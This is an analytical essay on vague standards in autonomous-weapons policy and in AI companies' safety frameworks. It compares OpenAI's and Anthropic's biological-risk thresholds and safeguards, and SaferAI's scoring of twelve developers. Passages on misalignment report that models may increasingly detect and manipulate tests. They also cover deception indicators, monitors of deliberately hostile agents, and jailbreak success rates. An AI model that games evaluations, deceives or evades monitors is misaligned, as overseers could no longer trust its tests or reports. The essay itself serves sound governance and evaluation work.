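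NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. The quoted phrase nearly repeats the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principle, so it cannot help anyone interpret the American phrase. Responsibility is easier to check because a reviewer can ask which officer is responsible for an attack, though that officer may have had no way to prevent a mistake.

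The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and work by consensus, so a successful text has to satisfy both the states that insist on "control" and those that resist it. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A reviewer applying that phrase would have to interpret both "judgement" and "control", neither of which is defined.

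An earlier result of the talks is more useful for testing. In a 2023 report, the participating states agreed that, when necessary, they should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Testers can check limits like these, but under the report each state decides when they are necessary and how tight to make them. The negotiators were due to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026.

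So none of these phrases would settle the argument between the two reviewers. "Control" would at least make the jammed radio link harder to ignore, and the restrictions on targets, time and area could become tests if someone set specific limits.

### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until September 3, to issue the new version. It also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* described this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. According to Human Rights Watch, however, the department's general rules already required it to update or cancel its directives within ten years.

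The order followed a dispute over a much stricter rule. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A ban on fully autonomous use is easier to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a reviewer only has to establish whether the weapon is autonomous. The memorandum instead directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which US forces depend.

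The memorandum never mentions human judgment. It refers to human oversight only in a complaint that competitors show "little regard" for it. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up AI adoption while ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with an external regulator.

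The memorandum defines those four properties, and its definition of "controllability" could change the result of a review. It defines the term as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Once the enemy jams the loitering munition's link, nobody can monitor or correct it. If the new directive required this kind of controllability at every moment of flight for approval, the munition would fail, although it could pass under the current text. An order meant to speed up adoption would then have produced a stricter rule for weapons that lose contact. The department could also choose a looser reading, which the munition would satisfy by disarming itself when its time runs out.

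"Reliability" is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers can test that once somebody specifies the requirement and the conditions, but the memorandum specifies neither. It does order defense and intelligence officials to submit standardized methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days (by October 3). Those methods could eventually give reviewers a common way to measure properties such as reliability. The memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate".

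By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no sign of a published update to the directive. The department may be late, or it may have issued a text without releasing it. If it has issued one, it must explain the reasons for the change in its notice to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest public version leaves the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged.

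Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned forces to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, Vincent (2026) reported on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The reported milestones include talking with Congress about giving the command its own acquisition authorities and nominating a commander by January 7. They do not include revising the directive, even though a command that buys autonomous weapons quickly may need senior review for some of them.

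### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host US forces. A host country might respond by restricting US access to its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

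The letter contains six questions, which Gallego wanted answered by June 26. Three ask how the department will prevent friendly fire, protect civilians in host countries, and balance rapid adoption against the danger of manipulation. The other three are more factual:

- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory?
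- Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often does it do so?
- Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have dedicated staff for this?

Gallego also asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if the new directive curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. His question treats the present level of judgment as a baseline. But the current directive does not measure that level, so it would be hard for Gallego to show that a new text had lowered it, or for Hegseth to show that it had not. It would be much easier to verify whether the department had shortened its testing, another of Gallego's concerns.

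### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. The draft keeps the directive's phrase and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill does not detail what the required judgment would look like. That is true of the phrase itself, but the draft also lists features weapons must have, and several are fairly concrete.

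The table uses the Arms Control Association's description of the draft. The second and third columns assess how a reviewer could apply each provision.

| Provision | What reviewers could check as present or absent | What still needs a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | An operator has a display and a link to the weapon | How many weapons one person may supervise, and for how long the link may fail |
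| A method of intervention or termination | The stop command exists and works in a test | How quickly and how often it must succeed |
| Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control | The mechanism exists and responds to a simulated fault | Which faults it must handle, and how reliably |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Data reach the controller | How much detail and delay is "adequate" |
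| Records of target selection data and logic | The weapon produces a record | How complete and understandable the record must be |
| Compliance with law, treaties, rules of engagement and policy | Lawyers have completed a review | How confident they must be that the weapon will comply in use |
| A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | The repository exists and receives reports | How serious an event must be to count |

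The loitering munition has a stop command, so it would meet the basic requirement for a method of termination. But the draft, as described, does not settle whether crews who call off 17 of 20 attacks do so often enough. An added clause could settle this, for example by requiring crews to stop the attack within ten seconds in at least 19 of 20 exercises.

The requirement for supervision is harder to interpret. If an operator must be able to supervise the weapon throughout its flight, the munition fails the requirement as soon as the enemy jams its link, as would many other weapons that are useful because they can work without communications. If the weapon only needs a mode in which an operator can supervise it, the munition meets the requirement. The looser reading seems more likely, because the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and wanted the department to "maximize uses" of such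 technology. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating whether the requirement applies when communications fail.

Records could be especially useful to later reviewers. If the munition stored the camera image and the classification behind every attack, investigators could find out why it dived at the wrong vehicle in 6 of its 300 tests, and whether the same causes were likely to occur in combat. The records would help someone choose an acceptable error rate, though they would not establish one. The incident repository could do the same across many weapons, including for near misses that only a single unit would otherwise know about. The bill would also require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS.

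The draft would write the existing senior review into law, which should make the review harder for a future secretary to abolish by revising the directive. It also specifies criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments" and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". Both phrases closely follow the directive, so the law would contain the same open terms.

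The Arms Control Association notes that the same office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Fewer tests would weaken the evidence. If testers had run 100 attacks with the munition instead of 300, finding no violations of its time and area limits would have shown only that the true violation rate was below about 3 percent, instead of 1 percent.

The draft's ban on using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" needs much less interpretation. Reviewers might disagree about whether it covers a system that strongly recommends a launch to a person, but they would not need to decide how much human judgment is appropriate for a system that launches by itself. The ban does not cover AI that helps choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

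The provisions largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text. The full Senate had not yet taken up the annual defense bill when NOTUS reported on it, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, so the final law could change or omit these provisions.

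## What safeguards must follow when an AI model reaches a capability threshold?

Like the weapons directive, AI companies' safety frameworks have a trigger and a standard. OpenAI requires a model that reaches a capability threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. Neither company specifies how much risk may remain.

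Both companies change their rules often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version since February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing version 2 last summer. But OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, still covers the three categories that version 2 tracks, so version 2 still seems to be in use. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, although OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

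Both sets of rules cover biological weapons, which makes that risk a good one for comparing them.

### OpenAI's High threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means the help must go beyond what the novice could get from tools available in 2021. The fixed year is useful because each new model might look like only a small improvement if it were compared with the last one. But OpenAI does not specify how much help is "meaningful".

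To test whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, since attackers may find ways around refusals. The biological tests cover five stages, from forming an idea to releasing the agent. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand. This score is close to an acceptance criterion for the trigger, but it does not alone determine whether the model has reached the threshold. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges all the evidence together and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies.

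A model at the High level must have security controls during development and, before release, "robust and effective" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Military Standard 882E rates each hazard by severity and probability, but OpenAI has in effect adopted only the severity scale. A reviewer can tell whether an imagined attack would be severe, but OpenAI doesn't state how unlikely the attack must be for the safeguards to suffice.

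The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. OpenAI can defend its safeguards against malicious users with one or more of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

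OpenAI suggests ways to measure these claims. Red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) can record how much effort they need to succeed. Engineers can measure what share of harmful requests the monitors detect and how long the company takes to block a new jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to give help it should refuse). But OpenAI sets no required values for these measurements. For example, monitors must stop misuse before it reaches an "unacceptable scale of harm" and within an "acceptable time frame".

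In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced version 2 and promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The objection overlooks a useful clause that requires OpenAI to identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure its efficacy "and an efficacy threshold". If OpenAI wrote down before testing that its monitors must detect 99 percent of harmful requests, for instance, two reviewers could check the result against that figure. But the framework sets no minimum for the threshold, does not specifically require OpenAI to publish it, and has no rule for what happens when a safeguard misses it. AI Lab Watch's complaint is still fair for outsiders, who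 cannot tell from the framework how strict OpenAI will be.

After studying the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

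OpenAI's framework prohibits releasing a High model with insufficient safeguards, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient and may accept the residual risk. This resembles 882E, except that at OpenAI the same person decides at every level of risk.

OpenAI's Critical threshold has the firmest consequence. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Two reviewers could agree on whether OpenAI has specified any, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, and the framework sets no minimum for it.

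In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting it after a model called Astra neared that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then designated Astra as the company's first Critical model on September 1, 2026.

### Anthropic's floor and its recommendation

Anthropic's policy has a table that lists, for each capability threshold, the company's own plan and its recommendation to every developer. Two of the thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons.

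A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives no baseline year here, so a reviewer must decide what to compare the model's help with.

The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is more specific. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team with the model could do everything from designing a weapon to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to notes to the table, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, the specialists number in the hundreds, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The comparison can be with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A reviewer could design a fairly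 good experiment from this description, although nobody could safely carry out the last steps.

When a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic will maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a system Anthropic has largely abandoned for future models.) The protections include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. These must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", Anthropic's name for its first set. The protections also include exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls.

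The rule for classifiers is the most testable part of either company's standard for biological misuse. Engineers can try the same attacks on the old and new classifiers and count how many succeed against each. They would have to agree on which attacks to include, since a new kind of jailbreak might defeat both.

A more serious weakness is that the rule does not become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a new model would be twice as likely to cause harm without safeguards, and the classifiers fail as often as before, the residual risk doubles even though Anthropic has kept its promise.

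At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least the same strength to a wider range of uses. The protections don't have to be harder to defeat. Anthropic will also identify the most worrying paths to such weapons and share policy recommendations with governments.

Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is stricter at the higher capability threshold. At the lower threshold, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This will probably require a strong case that attackers cannot easily find reliable, lasting ways around the safeguards. At the higher threshold, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the recommendation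 for the lower threshold. It makes no such prediction for the higher one.

Anthropic acknowledges that "strong argument" is a difficult standard because developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but for now the decision belongs to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

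Anthropic puts the evidence in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report describes the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed the thresholds, whether Anthropic is meeting the recommended standards, and why the benefits justify the risks.

If Anthropic falls short of a recommended standard, the Risk Report should disclose the gap. The policy requires the company to delay a model only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors. In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing", and it can pause whenever it chooses. In November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's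 recent steps as voluntary and unilateral (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company can evidently pause without a rule requiring it, but outsiders cannot predict from such discretion when it will pause again.

### One model, two reviewers

An invented model shows which disagreements the two frameworks can settle. The company that built it has these results:

- In a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles one step in making a known pathogen, 10 of 100 biology graduates succeeded with the tools of 2021. In another group of 100, 25 succeeded with the model's help.
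- Testers made 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help past the classifiers, and 10 succeeded. The company's first classifiers let through 40 of the same attempts.
- After 300 hours of work, one skilled tester found a jailbreak that worked on most questions. The company blocked it three days later.

The model clearly helped, since the difference between the groups is too large to put down to chance, but with so few people the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 percentage points. One reviewer considers this gain "meaningful" and "significant" and concludes that the model has reached both companies' thresholds for novices. The other points out that someone who can do one step cannot necessarily make a weapon. Neither framework gives a figure that would settle the disagreement.

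The reviewers agree that the new classifiers are at least as robust as the first ones against these attacks, so the model passes that part of Anthropic's own plan.

The two reviewers disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk or support a "strong argument". One accepts a 1 percent failure rate and a repair within three days, because making a weapon takes much longer than that. The other notes that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The first reviewer replies that the company would probably ban the account before then. Both could be right, depending on how quickly the company detects repeated attempts and how many useful answers an attacker needs.

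A year later, the company builds a better model, and 50 of 100 graduates complete the exercise with it. The classifiers still let through 10 of 1,000 attempts and still meet Anthropic's floor. But the gain over the tools of 2021 has risen from 15 percentage points to 40, so each answer that gets through is likely to be more useful to an attacker.

The most important disagreements come from a few words:

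| Wording | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful" assistance | OpenAI's threshold | How much better novices must do than with the tools of 2021 |
| "significantly" help | Anthropic's lower threshold | How much help counts, and compared with what |
| "robust and effective" | OpenAI's safeguard standard | How often attacks may succeed, and how skilled the testers must be |
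| "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's safeguard standard | How much residual risk is acceptable |
| "at least as robust" | Anthropic's own plan | Which attacks to use in the comparison |
| "strong argument" | Anthropic's recommendation | Who must find it convincing, and what would refute it |
| "reliably, sustainably" circumvent | Anthropic's recommendation | How often a jailbreak must work, and for how long |

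### Why Anthropic gave up its higher safety levels

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic's policy originally consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

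The first version also required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and to leave a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It considered the danger minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader standards.

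Anthropic was probably right that being three days late made no difference to safety. But it could identify the lapse only because the rule contained a number, which a standard like "strong argument" lacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This sounded firm and implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry and introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that do not bind the company.

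In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not good evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

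Evaluators may not be able to agree on whether an AI model has crossed a biological capability threshold, even with good data. This is a problem with the trigger for safeguards rather than with the safeguard standard. Weapons policy has less trouble with its trigger, because two lawyers can usually agree on whether a weapon selects its own targets. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it found that it could make only a weak case for other companies or governments to act while it was uncertain itself.

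The second reason was that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing growth and competitiveness. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, that grades the security of AI models. RAND judged that its top grade, SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against their purpose.

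The policy also argues that if one careful developer pauses and the rest do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, giving their own views and not the organization's, were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report that admits high risk while justifying release would not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without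 becoming more transparent.

Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause about competitors. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because it might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments that nobody would keep. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards, and they welcomed the Risk Reports, particularly because these also cover some models that only the company's staff can use.

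They still found that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They suggested some commitments it could have made regardless of what competitors did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These would be easy to check, but they are process requirements and would not establish that the safeguards work.

The redesign removed few acceptance criteria, because the old policy had never defined "acceptable levels" or the standards for level 4. The larger loss was the consequence of unacceptable risks, since outsiders could at least argue under the old policy that Anthropic had to stop. They will now usually get a more detailed explanation of why it did not stop.

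Some of the Roadmap's goals are easier to test than anything in the old higher levels. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that had run from April to September.

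That goal had a deadline and a comparison group, both chosen in advance. But Anthropic had to judge whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and 20 minor jailbreaks may or may not outweigh one serious one. The goal also measures how well Anthropic finds vulnerabilities rather than how many remain.

### Misuse, theft and misalignment

The frameworks cover theft and misalignment as well as misuse. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training the model, could run a copy without any classifiers. A misaligned model would pursue aims its developers did not intend. The frameworks are most concrete about preventing theft and least concrete about misalignment.

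OpenAI requires a long list of security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication for employees, incident response staff on call at all hours, and regular outside audits of the controls. A reviewer can check whether most of these are in place. But they are largely process requirements, and a company could follow all of them and still have its model weights stolen by a skilled foreign intelligence service.

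Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at the threshold for novel weapons, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Using an outside organization's scale is useful because the company cannot quietly redefine it. But "roughly" leaves room for interpretation, and Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

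Anthropic itself has committed to keeping its ASL-3 security, which covers fewer attackers. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised employees. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That argument is sensible for weapons that novices could make, but weaker for novel weapons, where a single well-funded team with a stolen copy could be enough.

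OpenAI lists five claims that a company could make about misalignment: that the model cannot act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that it works under effective oversight, or that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. Some are reasonably easy to test. Engineers can check whether a model has internet access, and can build a deliberately hostile agent and count how often the monitors catch it. The claim about values is much harder to test because it requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of behavior such as deception.

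AI Lab Watch welcomed OpenAI's attention to misaligned models inside the company but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. These safeguards also do not apply to every dangerous model. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI's main table requires protection against misuse and theft but not against misalignment. A second table lists a report on misalignment only as a "potential response" for models that can carry out long plans on their own.

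Anthropic recommends a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. For its own models, it plans to describe their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. This plan commits Anthropic to disclosure but sets no required level of safety. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation but will not guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

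Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument as a series of claims with graded likelihoods. It considers it "very unlikely" that Anthropic has failed to notice severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior, and it describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This structure lets a critic dispute a single claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

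But readers can combine the claims into an estimate of residual risk only if they attach numbers to the words. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent, the residual risk is 5 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 2 percent. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 1 percent and 70 percent, gets 0.3 percent. Both accept every claim, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost seven.

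## How measurable are the promised safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic leave important terms in their safeguard standards open to interpretation, and most other companies' standards are vaguer still. The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit. No company in the study scored above 10 percent for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. Some companies are much clearer about security, however, and a few thresholds come close to acceptance criteria.

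Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI against 65 criteria. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they describe an ideal rather than what AI companies usually do. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention a practice, 50 percent means it covers the practice with important gaps, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard.

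Anthropic came first with 34 percent overall, just ahead of OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already found among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Copying would help least with risk tolerances and thresholds. The group of criteria that includes them has a ceiling of 39 percent, compared with 75 percent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow governance practices from banks or nuclear operators, but that good methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet.

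The overall scores are a poor guide to whether a company has acceptance criteria, and the scores on individual criteria are much more informative. If you multiply out the study's weights, numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse account for only about 0.85 percent of the total. A company that replaced vague promises with excellent thresholds would gain less than one percentage point, about as much as it could gain for encouraging employees to speak up.

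### Words and numbers

The table shows the criteria that matter most for a reviewer who wants to know whether a model passes.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | 3 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | 25% (Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI) | 8 of 12 |
| Security thresholds in words | 90% (G42) | 2 of 12 |
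| Security thresholds in numbers | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 11 of 12 |
| Misuse safeguard thresholds in words | 75% (OpenAI) | 5 of 12 |
| Misuse safeguard thresholds in numbers | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |
| Reasons why each pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 of 12 |
| A risk tolerance that combines numbers for severity and probability | 0% | 12 of 12 |

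Ten of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on setting numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Engineers could test a model against that threshold if the company also specified which attacks to try.

The trigger for safeguards is often vague too. Even the four companies that scored 25 percent for numerical capability thresholds did not necessarily provide a number. Amazon's threshold for weapons is that a model gives "material uplift" to a non-expert. Amazon explains that researchers can measure uplift by comparing groups with and without the model, but it does not specify how large the difference must be. The Pentagon's test manual similarly provides a measurement for human judgment without a pass mark.

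A company could derive its pass mark from the highest risk it is willing to tolerate, but none has published a tolerance that would allow this. xAI comes closer than most. It defines a catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but sets no limit on how likely one may be. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also lacks such a limit. For comparison, Stelling and colleagues offer "<1% chance of >$500M economic damage per year" as a complete tolerance.

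A company that hasn't set a risk tolerance cannot show that its safeguards keep risk below that level, and none of the twelve companies showed this. Google DeepMind scored highest on this point because it gives reasons for some of its pairings. For example, it argues that a certain kind of model needs much stronger security because a thief could use it to develop still more powerful models. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much risk would remain.

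Outsiders would also have trouble checking the safeguards. Only OpenAI and G42 describe outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both leave it to their own discretion. All twelve companies scored 0 percent on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Developers do measure safeguards, despite the lack of numbers in their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) collected the success rates that developers had reported for prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts an input to get around a model's safeguards. The rates had fallen over time, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. These figures cover models released up to July 2025 and do not measure how easily someone could get help with a biological weapon, but they show that companies can count successful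 attacks and publish the results.

Because attackers can keep trying, a threshold must also specify the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent and has about a 7 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model with that success rate would meet a limit of 10 percent per attempt but far exceed a limit of 10 percent per attacker.

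Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, partly because developers release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. A company that wrote a number into its framework today might therefore choose the wrong one. It could still commit to a number for a particular set of attacks and revise it as testing improves.

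### Where the frameworks are specific

OpenAI scored 75 percent for making three separate claims about misuse, covering jailbreaks, monitoring and access. A reviewer can at least tell which claim OpenAI is making and what kind of evidence would count against it. This is an advantage over Meta, which scored 10 percent because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them.

On security the positions are reversed. OpenAI lists many security measures but scored only 10 percent for its security thresholds, because it does not state what those measures must achieve. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent. It describes which attackers its security should stop at each level of danger. At one level, for example, it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organization, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model's weights.

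That describes the attacker clearly but not the odds, and G42 scored 0 percent for quantitative security thresholds. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The high score may still be deserved, but someone without that connection should check it.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, an outside scale that Anthropic's recommendations also refer to. No other company scored above 10 percent for numerical security thresholds. However, Google DeepMind "recommended" the stronger security in the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, and its safeguards depend partly on whether the rest of the industry adopts similar ones.

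OpenAI has one capability threshold with a number in it, for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. A model reaches the threshold if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, 4 weeks instead of 20), and keeps this up for several months. Reviewers could still disagree about what counts as a generation and how many months are "several", but they would have far less room to disagree than they do over "meaningful" assistance. The threshold determines when OpenAI needs stronger safeguards but doesn't specify how good those safeguards must be.

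Companies are generally more precise about security measures than about safeguards against misuse. Combining the best practices gives a score of 74 percent for security measures and 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standard it uses, which is easy to check but is a process requirement. Stelling and colleagues think the gap exists because security teams can draw on established rules, while those who protect AI models against misuse have few precedents.

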